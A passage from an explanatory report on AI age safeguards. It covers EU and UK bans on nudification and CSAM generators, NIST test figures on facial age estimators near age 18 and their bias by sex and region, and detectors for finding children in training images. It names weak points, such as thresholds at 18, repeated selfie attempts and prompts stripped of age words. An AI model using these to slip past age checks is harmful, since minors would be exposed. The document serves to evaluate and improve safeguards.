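The ban applies to the provider of an image generator only if such images are the system's intended purpose, or if they are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A business or person using a system breaks the rule only by using it for the purpose of making the forbidden material. Edits that expose no more of a person's intimate parts and do not change the nature of any sexual activity fall outside the first prohibition. For CSAM, INHOPE's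 *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from an international network of reporting hotlines, notes a limited defence under national law that can cover authorised testing of AI systems. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

The wording Jarovsky quotes calls for safeguards without prescribing an age estimator. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so more detail should follow (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026).

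Digital-rights groups have criticized the ban for reasons other than age checks. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) calls the prohibitions rushed and objects that companies can still export systems the EU forbids at home. Enforcement has barely begun. The day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

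British law makes a similar division. It forbids possessing intimate images of under-18s, whether real or artificial, and sharing intimate images of anyone without consent. Creating or requesting such images of adults without their consent has also been illegal since 6 February 2026. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police guidance on further offences aimed at the tools.

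### What the defenders reply

Defenders of age triggers answer that rules that ignore age also block things adults may lawfully do. The EU's wording allows intimate images of adults who explicitly consent, and sexual images of fictional adults. A general ban on sexual content blocks both. A restriction on photorealistic uploads blocks much more, since it can stop a 60-year-old from animating a family portrait. Sora 2's test results do not measure this loss, because the 97.6% figure covers only videos that OpenAI's policy allowed.

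This reply is weak when applied to the conduct in the Grok case. Undressing a stranger without consent is wrong whether the stranger is 17 or 37, and a developer loses no legitimate use by refusing both. The reply is stronger for services that make adult fiction or pornography, where a rule applied regardless of age would ban the product itself.

Some protections also make no sense unless the service knows a user's age. If OpenAI applied ChatGPT's teen protections to everyone, a 40-year-old novelist would get the settings meant for a 14-year-old. A law that keeps minors away from pornography requires some way to tell who is a minor, though that could be a digital wallet rather than a face scan. Ortutay likewise argues that Meta's protections for children are of little use if the company can't tell which users are children.

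So the dispute is narrower than it first appears. Where conduct is harmful at every age, the critics have the better argument, and an age estimate adds a way to fail. Where adults may do something that minors may not, a developer must establish age somehow or withhold the thing from everyone. Whether an estimate is good enough for those cases depends on several questions of fact:

- How often do estimators take 16- and 17-year-olds for adults, and how many young adults does a safe margin above 18 stop?
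- Are some groups of people much more likely than others to end up with the wrong settings?
- Does accuracy on clear, front-facing portraits carry over to ordinary photographs, with their turned heads, poor light and partly hidden bodies?
- Can an estimator judge the apparent age of a generated person, and do human viewers agree on the answer?
- How easily can a determined user, including a teenager with no technical skill, push an estimate over the threshold?
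- How much harm follows from a missed minor and from a wrongly flagged adult, and would a rule without age prevent more harm for the same loss of lawful use?

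## How accurate estimates are near age 18

The best age estimators are now wrong by about two years on average for people aged 18 to 24, which is far better than a decade ago. But a threshold at exactly 18 would probably still let through around four in ten 17-year-olds. A challenge age of 25 works much better, though the improvement depends heavily on the estimator and the photograph.

### How NIST tests the software

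The most detailed public figures come from NIST's continuing evaluation of age estimation software. Developers anywhere can submit software for free, and can send a new version every four months. NIST runs the software on its own computers without examining how it works, and keeps the test photographs private so developers can't train on them. The submissions are prototypes and may differ from the products the companies sell.

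Hanaoka and colleagues use more than eleven million photographs from four government collections:

| Collection | Photographs | Conditions | Main use in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | 6.2 million | US consular offices in Mexico; a minority are pictures of printed photographs | Comparison with 2014 |
| Border | 2.7 million | Webcam, often with the head turned or a bright background | Effect of poor quality |
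| Mugshot | 1.5 million | Standard equipment, after an arrest in the US | Accuracy on standard portraits |
| Application | 1.1 million | US immigration offices, with dedicated lighting, a plain background and no glasses | Challenge ages and region of birth |

People in all four collections posed for an official purpose, so ages are probably easier to estimate even from the border pictures than from many family snapshots. The test does not cover make-up, disguises or users who retake a selfie until it passes.

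### Progress since 2014

NIST kept the visa photographs from an earlier study, so it can compare old and new software on the same faces. In 2014 the best algorithm had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 4.3 years and came within five years of the true age for 67% of the photographs. The best MAE was 3.1 years in the first new round in 2024, and an algorithm from the company Regula had lowered it to 2.6 years by August 2025. Still, no new algorithm was more accurate than the 2014 leader on more than about two thirds of the photographs.

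For people aged 18 to 24, the lowest MAE in the August 2025 update was 1.9 years on mugshots, 2.2 on application photographs, 2.4 on border photographs and 2.6 on visa photographs.

For a trigger, the more useful measure is the share of 17-year-olds whom the software estimates to be 25 or over. The lowest rate fell from 4.7% in the first round to 1.7% in May 2026, with most of the fall coming early. Idemia reached 2.4%, give or take 1.1 percentage points, in autumn 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*. The German company Dermalog achieved the 1.7% rate, but its margin of error overlaps with Idemia's, so the improvement since 2024 could be due to chance.

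Dermalog's estimator has improved substantially between versions. The previous version estimated that 15.2% of 17-year-olds were 25 or over, a worse result than most of its competitors had. A developer therefore needs to know which version of an estimator it is buying, and to check the results again after an update.

The best algorithm depends on the task. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti* reports that in NIST's July 2025 round, Yoti had the lowest mean absolute error for ages 13 to 16, but Idemia let through the smallest share of 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 25. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, reports that rankings also change with image resolution, demographic group and the weight given to each age.

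### Why a threshold at exactly 18 fails

A simple model shows how an average error of two years or so affects people close to the limit. Suppose an estimator has no bias, so its overestimates and underestimates balance out, and its errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation σ of 3 years. The MAE of such an estimator is about 0.8 × σ, or 2.4 years, which is similar to the best results in NIST's test. The probability that it puts a person of age a at or above a threshold T is

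P = 1 − Φ((T − a) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

For someone who turned 17 today, like the hypothetical Mara, the two thresholds give

T = 18: P = 1 − Φ(1/3) ≈ 37%

T = 25: P = 1 − Φ(8/3) ≈ 0.4%

Mara's estimate of 19.5 would be nothing unusual. The model gives one in five people of her age an estimate at least that high.

A 17-year-old's chance of passing the model's age check rises as their 18th birthday approaches. With a threshold of 18, the chance is almost exactly 50% on the day before the birthday and averages 43% across all 17-year-olds. With a threshold of 25, the average is 0.6%. The threshold of 18 also flags about half of people who have just turned 18.

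If more accurate software halved σ to 1.5 years, it would still let through 25% of people on their 17th birthday. Reducing that to 1% would require a σ of about 0.43 years, which corresponds to an MAE of 0.34 years, or four months. Hanaoka and colleagues found that the best algorithm had an MAE of 0.34 years for children under one in the Mexican visa photographs, compared with 3.5 years for 30-year-olds. Age is easier to estimate this precisely in babies because their faces change much more in a month than the face of someone about to turn 18.

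NIST has so far found no evidence that software trained only to classify people as over or under an age limit does this better than software that estimates age in years. For most algorithms, the yes/no function and the numeric estimate let through the same share of minors to within 0.1 percentage points. This is to be expected, since many developers simply compare the estimate with the limit to produce the yes/no result.

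Three yes/no functions seemed to do better. With a challenge age of 25, the one from the French company Unissey let through 6.1% of boys aged 14 to 17, compared with 10.7% for its numeric estimator. But Unissey's software returns whole years, and its yes/no function required an age above 25 rather than 25 or above, so the challenge age was effectively 26. The other two algorithms also return whole years, and may have done better for the same reason.

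This is weak evidence against specialised classifiers, because few developers seem to have built one. NIST has since changed the rules to encourage them. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) asks developers to submit a yes/no function only if it does something more sophisticated than compare an estimate with a threshold. A specialised classifier would still have to separate 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds who look the same.

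### Bias and large errors

The model predicts better accuracy than NIST measured. The table shows the share of people whom the software estimated to be 25 or over from application photographs, weighting both sexes and six regions of birth equally. Of the 33 algorithms in the August 2025 update, Regula's was among the best at age 17, Ondato's was the median and Hangzhuo AIlu's was the worst.

| True age | Model (no bias, σ = 3) | Regula | Ondato | Hangzhuo AIlu |
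|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 24.6% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.7% | 44.4% |
| 17 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 7.8% | 52.2% |
| 20 | 6.8% | 12.0% | 24.8% | 71.7% |

(A 20-year-old is an adult, so the last row shows only how often the software overestimates by about five years.)

The weakest algorithm has a large upward bias. About half of its estimates for 17-year-olds are 25 or higher, so its typical error at that age is an overestimate of at least seven years. If its overestimates and underestimates were balanced, about half of its estimates would be above 17 and far fewer would reach 25.

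Regula's results are harder to explain. An average overestimate of one year would raise the model's figures to about 0.1% at age 14, 1.6% at 17 and 12% at 20, which is close to what NIST measured. Such a bias is plausible, since Regula's estimates on the visa photographs averaged 1.2 years too high across all ages. But an estimator with that bias and a σ of 3 would have an MAE of about 2.5 years, and Regula's MAE for 14- to 17-year-olds in the application photographs was only 1.5 years for boys and 2.4 for girls. This suggests that most of its estimates are closer than the model assumes, while a few are much too high. This could happen if the software works well for most groups of people and overestimates the ages of the rest by several years.

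A developer can easily correct a steady bias by subtracting the average overestimate or raising the threshold by the same amount. Rare large errors are harder to guard against, because the threshold has to be high enough to catch the few people whose ages the software badly overestimates. To miss fewer than 1% of 17-year-olds, a service would need a challenge age of 26 with Regula's algorithm, 29 with Ondato's and 36 with Hangzhuo AIlu's. A higher challenge age also stops more adults.

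Algorithms with the same MAE can miss very different shares of minors. Among girls aged 14 to 17 in the application photographs, one algorithm from the Taiwanese company Cyberlink and one from the Czech Technical University both had an MAE of 3.7 years. At a challenge age of 25, Cyberlink's algorithm missed 2.3% of the girls, while the university's missed 10%.

A single miss rate for "under-18s" can also mislead, because it depends on what share of those tested are close to 18. In a test with equal numbers of 14-, 15-, 16- and 17-year-olds, Regula's algorithm would miss 1.0%, less than half its rate at age 17. Adding younger children would lower the figure further.

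For teenagers generally, newer software has a lower MAE than the three to five years that Lueks and colleagues cited. By August 2025, Idemia's algorithm had an MAE of 1.7 years for boys aged 14 to 17 and 1.9 for girls in the application photographs. A trigger is therefore much less likely to miss a 14-year-old, but a threshold at 18 is still unreliable.

### Poorer photographs and glasses

Border officers take their pictures in a hurry. Travellers may turn their heads by up to 45 degrees, and bright backgrounds can leave faces too dark. The pictures are also small, with an average of 38 pixels between the eyes, compared with 69 in the visa photographs. For girls aged 14 to 17, the change from application to border photographs had very different effects on five algorithms at a challenge age of 25:

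| Algorithm | MAE, application | MAE, border | Missed, application | Missed, border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 1.9 years | 2.1 years | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Regula | 2.4 years | 2.9 years | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Yoti | 3.1 years | 5.0 years | 5.6% | 19.7% |
| Jumio | 4.8 years | 9.4 years | 8.8% | 42.9% |
| Unissey | 3.7 years | 3.5 years | 12.7% | 10.6% |

Idemia's results barely changed on the border photographs and Unissey's improved slightly, so an estimator can work with pictures of this quality. Regula's mean absolute error rose by only half a year, but it missed three times as many girls. Most of the other algorithms also did worse on these photographs, several by a wide margin.

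An age estimator that is accurate on one kind of photograph may be less accurate on another, even when both are official portraits. For people aged 18 to 24, an algorithm from Brno University of Technology had a mean absolute error of 2.8 years on mugshots and 10.5 years on visa photographs. Developers who want to check uploads should therefore test an estimator on pictures like the ones their users will send.

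The software rarely warns its operator that a picture is unsuitable. Almost every algorithm returned an age for nearly all the photographs, including the poor ones. Jumio's was an exception. It gave no estimate for 4% to 5% of the border photographs, but still made large errors on the rest. Hanaoka and colleagues point out that a neural network will process any array of pixels, whatever it shows. Unless the developer adds a quality check, an estimate from a blurred face looks as reliable as any other.

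NIST has not determined how much of the loss of accuracy comes from blur, lighting or head angle. It has begun to examine resolution separately, and its results page now shows mean absolute error (MAE) by the number of pixels between the eyes, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*.

NIST also compared border photographs of the same travellers with and without glasses, and four of the first six algorithms made larger errors for both sexes when the person wore glasses. In a phone video of a staff member, the estimates tended to be higher while he wore thick-rimmed glasses. The application photographs contain no glasses, so the miss rates based on them don't include this source of error.

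### Different photographs of the same person

The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself every day since 2000, and NIST bought 1,991 of the pictures. Between 2009 and 2015 he used one model of camera and held it the same way each time. Even so, estimates of his age changed by an average of one to three years from one day to the next, depending on the algorithm. Changes in his hair, clothes or lighting were enough to shift them.

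The first six algorithms almost never underestimated Kalina's age, and often overestimated it by about five years. Across all 33 algorithms in the later update, the MAE ranged from 3.0 to 10.8 years. The algorithm whose estimates changed least from day to day was the least accurate. Hanaoka and colleagues do not know why the software overestimates Kalina's age. The cause may be something in his appearance or something outside his face.

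An estimator can make two kinds of error with the same person, one that varies between pictures and one that persists. Averaging estimates from several pictures reduces only the first. If the variation between pictures were random, averaging nine estimates would cut it to a third, but a persistent overestimate of five years would remain.

The 37% in the model is an average across new 17-year-olds, not each person's chance of passing on every attempt. Some would pass a threshold of 18 nearly every time because the software consistently overestimates their age, and others would almost never pass. For those in between, the result may depend on the lighting or whether they smile, so a service that allows repeated attempts and accepts the highest estimate will miss more minors than NIST's single-photograph rates suggest.

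Giving the software an earlier photograph of the same person, along with their age at the time, can correct a persistent error. Hanaoka reports that this reduced the MAE of all five algorithms NIST tested this way. Idemia's fell from 3.0 years to 2.0, and Neurotechnology's from 5.5 to 3.6. But a service that knows a user's age in a dated photograph can calculate their current age without the software, and it will seldom have an earlier photograph of a stranger who appears in an uploaded picture. NIST now asks developers who want to submit this function to describe a real use for it.

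## Who is misjudged more often

Age estimators make bigger mistakes with some groups than with others. With most of the software NIST has tested, a 17-year-old girl is more likely than a boy of the same age to pass as 25, and girls born in West Africa are usually the most likely to. The best recent software misses far fewer minors in every group, but it still misses some groups several times as often as others.

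### Why NIST groups people by region of birth

NIST has no reliable record of the ethnicity of the people in its photographs. The mugshots come with race labels, but Hanaoka and colleagues don't trust them. They use country of birth, which is recorded with the immigration application photographs. They group 34 countries into six regions, leaving out countries such as the United States, Britain and France, where so many families came from other continents that birthplace is a poor guide to ancestry.

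The regions are coarse. Nigeria alone is home to Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and many other peoples, whom NIST cannot tell apart. None of the six regions covers the Americas or the Middle East.

AI researchers often compare groups by skin tone, usually on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised to describe how easily skin burns in the sun. Hanaoka and colleagues decided against it, arguing that the scale measures pigmentation poorly even in a clinic, and that the colour of skin in a photograph also depends on the lighting and the camera. More importantly, software can also pick up other features, such as cheekbones, jaws, eyelids and lips. In face recognition, many algorithms confuse two people from West Africa, or two people from China, more often than two people from elsewhere, regardless of skin tone. NIST still used region of birth in May 2026, for instance in *innovatrics_003* (2026),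 a report card on an algorithm from the Slovak company Innovatrics.

### Miss rates by sex and region

The table shows the percentage of 17-year-olds whom four algorithms estimated to be 25 or over in the August 2025 results. Hanaoka and colleagues calculated the margins of error by resampling the photographs 1,000 times and taking the range that covered 95% of the results.

| Region of birth | Neurotechnology 2023, boys | Neurotechnology 2024, boys | Innovatrics 2025, girls | Regula 2025, girls | Regula 2025, boys |
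|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Africa | 84 ± 4 | 10 ± 3 | 22 ± 4 | 9 ± 3 | 3 ± 2 |
| East Africa | 76 ± 4 | 12 ± 3 | 17 ± 4 | 7 ± 2 | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| East Asia | 36 ± 2 | 37 ± 2 | 1.4 ± 0.5 | 1.3 ± 0.5 | 0.2 ± 0.2 |
| South-East Asia | 28 ± 4 | 26 ± 5 | 1 ± 1 | 2 ± 1 | 1.1 ± 0.8 |
| South Asia | 20 ± 2 | 20 ± 2 | 4 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | 0.7 ± 0.5 |
| East Europe | 6 ± 2 | 6 ± 2 | 2 ± 1 | 2 ± 1 | 0 ± 0 |

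With Neurotechnology's 2023 algorithm, a challenge age of 25 would have worked tolerably for boys born in East Europe but would have missed 84% of boys born in West Africa. Nine months later, the company submitted a new version that cut the West African miss rate to 10% but did not change the rate for East Asian boys.

Neither Regula's algorithm nor the Innovatrics algorithm missed any of the East European boys. NIST reports a margin of error of zero for both results, because resampling a group that contains no mistakes always gives zero. The true miss rate could still be slightly higher. The rule of three, a common statistical shortcut, puts the upper limit at about 3 divided by the number of people tested. Every group of 17-year-olds contained at least 316 photographs, so the true rate is probably below 1%.

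West African girls had the highest miss rate with 25 of the 33 algorithms. But an earlier version of the estimator from Dermalog, which now has the lowest overall miss rate, missed 31% ± 5 of East European girls and 14% ± 3 of West African girls. Hanaoka and colleagues expect such differences because developers usually train on pictures they own or have collected themselves.

The difference between the sexes is more consistent. Among 14- to 17-year-olds, 30 of the 33 algorithms missed a larger share of girls than of boys at a challenge age of 25. Averaged over the six regions, Regula's miss rate for 17-year-olds was about 4% for girls and 0.9% for boys.

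NIST's 2026 updates show progress, mostly in the average size of the errors (MAE). The American company ROC had the lowest MAE of any developer for West African women (2.9 ± 0.2 years), West African men (2.5 ± 0.2) and South Asian women (2.5 ± 0.08), according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. It ranked 12th and 13th for East Asians and, despite its low MAE, 25th on false positives for ages 17 to 22. In May, Biometric Update reported that gaps between groups were shrinking among the newest algorithms. Innovatrics had brought its MAE for East African men and women below 3.5 years, and Cognitec had reduced its error for East African women.

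### Absolute and relative gaps

The absolute gap between two groups' miss rates is their difference in percentage points, and the relative gap is their ratio. If a developer improves an estimator so that one group's miss rate falls from 40% to 4% and another's from 10% to 1%, the absolute gap shrinks from 30 points to 3, but minors in the first group are still four times as likely to be missed.

NIST summarises inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. For M groups with miss rates x₁ to x_M and an average rate μ,

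G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2M(M − 1)μ)

G is 0 if every group has the same miss rate and 1 if all the mistakes fall on one group. Because the formula divides by the average, G measures only relative gaps between groups, so halving every group's rate leaves it unchanged.

The next table covers all 12 combinations of sex and region for 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 25.

| Algorithm | Average miss rate | Lowest group | Highest group | Absolute gap | Gini |
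|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 52.2% | 34% | 68% | 34 points | 0.13 |
| Neurotechnology 2023 | 35.3% | 6% | 84% | 78 points | 0.41 |
| Innovatrics 2025 | 4.8% | 0% | 22% | 22 points | 0.71 |
| Cyberlink 2025 | 4.7% | 2% | 12% | 10 points | 0.34 |
| Regula 2025 | 2.4% | 0% | 9% | 9 points | 0.59 |

By the Gini coefficient, Hangzhuo AIlu's algorithm is the most equal of the 33, but only because it misses at least a third of every group. Regula's algorithm has a far worse Gini coefficient but misses far fewer West African girls. A developer comparing only the average rates would see almost no difference between Innovatrics and Cyberlink, but the Innovatrics algorithm misses nearly twice as many West African girls.

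Even accurate software can miss minors in one group many times more often than in another when the challenge age is high, because only unusually large overestimates then cause misses. The earlier bell-curve model, with its standard deviation of 3 years, illustrates this for two hypothetical groups of people aged 17 and a half, one estimated without bias and the other overestimated by 3 years on average. A threshold of 18 lets through 43% of the first group and 80% of the second, while a challenge age of 25 lets through 0.6% and 6.7%. The higher threshold reduces the absolute gap from about 36 percentage points to 6 but raises the ratio from just under 2 to about 11.

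The MAE can hide this almost completely. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (Athar, Koner and colleagues, 2026) tested an estimator built for Aadhaar, India's national identity programme. Its MAE was 2.79 years for men and 3.10 for women, a difference of less than four months. The gap was widest between the ages of 15 and 20, which matter most for a limit of 18. The true ages came from declared dates of birth, so some of the errors may lie in the records. As Athar and colleagues note, the international standard for age checks, ISO/IEC 27566-1, calls for parity in outcomes between groups, so a developer also has to compare the groups' rates of misses and wrongful flags.

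Averaging over ages can hide a bias too. At every age from 14 to 21, Cognitec's July 2025 algorithm overestimated the ages of West African women more, on average, than those of any other group. At most ages from 37 to 45, its estimates for them were the lowest of any group relative to true age. These errors would partly cancel out in a single average for West African women, although only the errors at younger ages affect a challenge age of 25.

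### What the same bias does in each use

If an estimator judges members of a group too old, it exposes their minors. If it judges them too young, it restricts their adults. The practical effect depends on whose age the estimator is judging:

| Image | Group judged too old | Group judged too young |
|---|---|---|
| User's selfie | More minors get adult settings without a second check | More adults must show a document or keep the minors' settings |
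| Uploaded picture | Adult rules apply to more pictures of minors | Stricter rules apply to more pictures of adults, often with no way to correct the mistake |
| Generated picture | More people who look like minors pass as adults | The service withholds more lawful pictures of adults |
| Training picture | More children stay in the dataset | More adults disappear from it |

A second check gives little protection to minors in groups whose ages the software overestimates, because those it classifies as adults never reach that check. If 2% of the minors who do reach it passed using someone else's document, about 24% of 17-year-old West African girls would end up with adult settings under the Innovatrics algorithm, compared with 2% of East European boys.

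At 18, the same bias helps West African women: 25% ± 4 of them would pass without showing a document, compared with 0.7% ± 0.5 of East European men. Almost everyone just over 18 faces a second check, as intended with a challenge age of 25, but some groups avoid it more often than others.

The direction of the bias can also change as software develops. In 2014, NIST found that estimators tended to underestimate the ages of adult women and Asians and overestimate those of South Americans. A service that used those estimators to enforce an age limit would have been more likely to restrict adult women and Asians unnecessarily.

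A low rate of wrongful flags therefore doesn't by itself show that an algorithm is accurate. According to Biometric Update, an algorithm that Entrust submitted to NIST in 2026 under the name Onfido had a false negative rate of 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men. It may be unusually accurate for women, or it may judge them too old, in which case it would also mistake more girls for adults. To tell which, a developer also needs the miss rate for girls.

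### Human judges and untested groups

Ganel and colleagues (2022), in *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated*, compared human observers with many of the leading AI systems of the time. The software was less accurate and more biased than the people, but the overall pattern of errors was similar. Both overestimated the ages of smiling faces, and the software did so by more. The software's accuracy also fell more sharply than people's for women, older adults and smiling faces.

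The comparison predates the software in NIST's current test, so it does not show whether people or machines are better now. The more important finding is the shared pattern, which Ganel and colleagues suggest comes from particular visual cues in the face, not from preconceptions about age. If so, some biases could persist even if the training pictures were perfectly balanced. The shared pattern also makes human guesses an imperfect standard for images without a known age, since a test based on them may count a shared bias as a correct answer.

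Much less evidence exists on disability, height and gender presentation. NIST breaks down its results by age, sex and region of birth. Athar and colleagues' test set included pictures of 192,096 people, but only 26 were recorded as transgender, too few to measure a difference in error rates. The researchers suggest that make-up and styling may explain some of the larger errors for women. If so, gender presentation would affect accuracy, but NIST does not test the effect of make-up.

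Software that examines the body as well as the face might classify an adult with dwarfism as a child, or a tall 15-year-old as an adult. Height can't directly affect an estimator that sees only the face, but a condition that changes the shape of the face or delays puberty could cause errors in either kind of software. These risks are plausible but unmeasured, so a service that relies on age estimates has little basis for telling disabled users how often it will misjudge them.

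### Remedies

Better training data helps. The model that Athar and colleagues started from had an MAE of 6.99 years on their Indian photographs. Retraining it on 1.45 million pictures from the same identity programme, with better face alignment, reduced the MAE to 2.94 years. Some of the gain must come from matching the cameras and framing as well as the population.

But the gap between men and women remained. The test set contained almost equal numbers of each, and the training pictures came from the same records, so a shortage of women probably doesn't explain it. Balancing the number of pictures may not close the gap if women's ages are harder to judge from the face, or if make-up hides some signs of age.

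Some evidence for balancing training data comes from gender classification software. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) compared models trained on two widely used sets of faces, UTKFace and FairFace, with one trained on a more balanced set. The model trained on the balanced set correctly classified 63.2% of women aged 60 to 69, compared with 57.9% for the FairFace model, though overall accuracy fell slightly. The result shows only that balancing can narrow gaps in a task related to age estimation.

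Separate thresholds for each group would correct the bias more directly. Hanaoka and colleagues suggest, as a rough rule, that raising the challenge age by a year has about the same effect as testing people a year younger. At a challenge age of 25, the Innovatrics algorithm missed 22% of West African girls aged 17 and 13% of those aged 16. Raising the challenge age to 26 for this group might therefore cut the miss rate for 17-year-olds to about 13%. It would have to be raised by several more years to match the rate for East European boys.

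To apply such thresholds, a service would have to ask users for their sex and ancestry or guess both from their faces. Users could lie to get the lowest threshold, and guessing would add another classifier's errors. The service may be unable to ask the person in an uploaded picture, and a generated person has no region of birth. Adults in some groups would also have to prove their age for longer than others, which the service would struggle to justify to them. An update to the algorithm could also make the thresholds wrong. A very high threshold for West African boys, set to suit Neurotechnology's 2023 algorithm, would have been far stricter than necessary with the 2024 version, while East Asian boys would still have needed a very high one.

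Raising the challenge age for everyone avoids the need to sort people. With Yoti's July 2025 algorithm, raising it from 25 to 28 cut the miss rate among 14- to 17-year-olds from 5.6% to 1.4% for girls and from 0.8% to 0.3% for boys. The absolute gap fell from 4.8 points to 1.1, but girls were still almost five times as likely to be missed. The share of adults facing a second check would rise from 9.2% to 15.2% if every age from 18 to 71 were equally common. For selfies, the extra checks may be a reasonable way to protect the groups whose ages the software overestimates. For uploaded and generated pictures, where a second check is rarely possible, the additional adults flagged would get the stricter rules.

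## Finding children in ordinary photographs

Unlike the portraits in NIST's tests, ordinary photographs may not show a face. The best detectors find roughly nine in ten of the ordinary photographs that show a child. A developer can raise that share to about 94%, but the detector then also flags a third of the photographs that show only adults.

### Ten thousand pictures from the web

Kireev, Creţu and colleagues built the dataset in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* because earlier test sets for detecting minors contained only pictures with visible faces. They started with CC3M, Google's collection of captioned web images, and downloaded the 2.3 million that were still online. Software that detects people, including statues and cartoon figures, found at least one in 42% of them. Two of the researchers then looked at a random 10,000 of those pictures,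 ignoring the captions, and decided whether each more likely than not showed someone under 18.

Two people checked 10,000 pictures for children. After discussing their answers, they agreed that 1,675 pictures showed a child and 8,262 did not, but still disagreed on 63. Kireev and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. That figure matches the 63 disagreements left after the discussion, so it doesn't show how often people agree before discussing the pictures.

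The first detectors tested did poorly. Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service, returns an age range for each face. When faces with a range midpoint below 18 were counted as children's, it found 61.0% of the child images. Using the lower end of the range instead raised this only to 64.1%. Most of the images it missed had hidden or partly visible faces. The language model DeepSeek-V3, which read only the captions, found 45.9%. Together, the two found 75.3% at best.

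### More than 20 detectors

Creţu and colleagues then tested more than 20 methods on these pictures and on 2,000 from LAION-Face, a collection of web images in which software has detected a face. They labelled the LAION-Face pictures themselves and found 237 with a child and 1,748 without. For each kind of evidence, the table shows the method that found the most child images.

| Pictures | Evidence | Detector | Child images found | Other images flagged | Flags that were correct |
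|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption | DeepSeek-V3 | 58.8% | 5.9% | 66.7% |
| CC3M | Image | LLaVA | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% |
| CC3M | Both | LLaVA and a keyword list | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| LAION-Face | Caption | DeepSeek-V3 | 67.5% | 7.0% | 56.5% |
| LAION-Face | Image | Amazon Rekognition | 86.1% | 7.1% | 62.2% |
| LAION-Face | Both | Amazon Rekognition and DeepSeek-V3 | 92.4% | 13.3% | 48.5% |

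DeepSeek-V3 did better on CC3M than in the earlier test because Creţu and colleagues gave it a definition of a child and asked it to explain its reasoning before answering.

Using the same midpoint rule, Rekognition found 61.0% of the child images in CC3M and 86.1% in LAION-Face. The most likely reason for the gap is that every LAION-Face picture contains a detectable face, though the collections also differ in other ways. The LAION-Face figure is based on only 237 child images, so it could be off by about four percentage points in either direction.

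The vision-language model LLaVA can detect children even when no face is visible, using clues such as a school uniform or a small body next to a large one. It found 87.9% of the child images in CC3M when asked only whether the image contained a child, and adding a definition of "child" to the question did not improve the result. Some of the test images were also in LLaVA's training data, but excluding them changed the detection rates by only two or three percentage points.

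These models are old by late-2026 standards, and current ones would probably find more children. The version of LLaVA that Creţu and colleagues used has only 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

### Why captions help

A caption can mention a child whose face is not visible in the photograph. It can also settle a doubtful case, such as a tall teenager described in the caption as a schoolboy.

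On LAION-Face, Rekognition alone missed 13.9% of the child images. Also flagging the pictures that DeepSeek-V3 identified from captions reduced this to 7.6%, so DeepSeek-V3 caught about 45% of the pictures that Rekognition had missed. That is lower than the 67.5% it finds among all child images, so the two detectors' misses partly overlap. Their false alarms overlap much less. Each flags about 7% of the pictures without a child, and together they flag 13.3%, nearly the sum of their separate rates.

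Many captions do not mention the child. Searching CC3M captions for "child" or "children" finds only 10.6% of the child images. Google also replaced names in the captions with general words, so a caption that once named a 14-year-old film star may now refer only to an "actor".

To catch more images of children, Creţu and colleagues compiled a list of 556 terms, including slang, misspellings and emojis. Their most sensitive method for CC3M gives LLaVA both the picture and the caption, and also flags any picture whose caption contains one of these terms, even inside a longer word, so "celebration" matches because it contains "brat". Such accidental matches help explain why the method flags 35.0% of the pictures without a child. When the researchers matched only whole words, the list alone found 46.0% of the child images and flagged 6.7% of the others.

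Uploaded photographs rarely come with a caption. A prompt that mentions "my son" or "this girl" may serve the same purpose, but a user who wants to avoid the stricter rules can leave such words out. The image-only results are therefore the safer guide for uploads.

### What a few percent means across billions of pictures

Developers train large image models on collections such as LAION-2B-en, which has about two billion captioned pictures. If 7% of them show a child, as in CC3M, that makes 140 million pictures. A detector that finds 93.9% of them leaves about 8.5 million in the training data.

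The filter also removes many pictures it should keep. On CC3M, the most sensitive method removed 27.2% of all pictures. Correctly identified pictures of children made up only about 6.6% of the collection, so roughly three quarters of the pictures it removed showed no child.

The LLaVA method found the most child images in CC3M, and the DeepSeek method found the most in LAION-Face. Labelling LAION-2B-en one picture at a time would take about 10 years with LLaVA and 476 years with DeepSeek. Developers can run many copies of LLaVA at once if they pay for the hardware, but DeepSeek limits how fast customers can send requests. Creţu and colleagues therefore used LLaVA to filter the 34 million available LAION-Face pictures, even though DeepSeek had found more child images in that dataset. The filtering took nine days on eight high-end graphics processors. It found 87.3% of the child images and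 missed an estimated 519,000.

Each remaining picture may show a real child who never agreed to be in the dataset. Human Rights Watch (2024) found 170 photographs of Brazilian children in LAION-5B, the larger collection that includes LAION-2B-en, after checking less than 0.0001% of it. Some captions or web addresses included the children's names. Human Rights Watch warns that models can reproduce pictures from their training data, and that people have used models trained on LAION-5B to make explicit images of children from innocent photographs.

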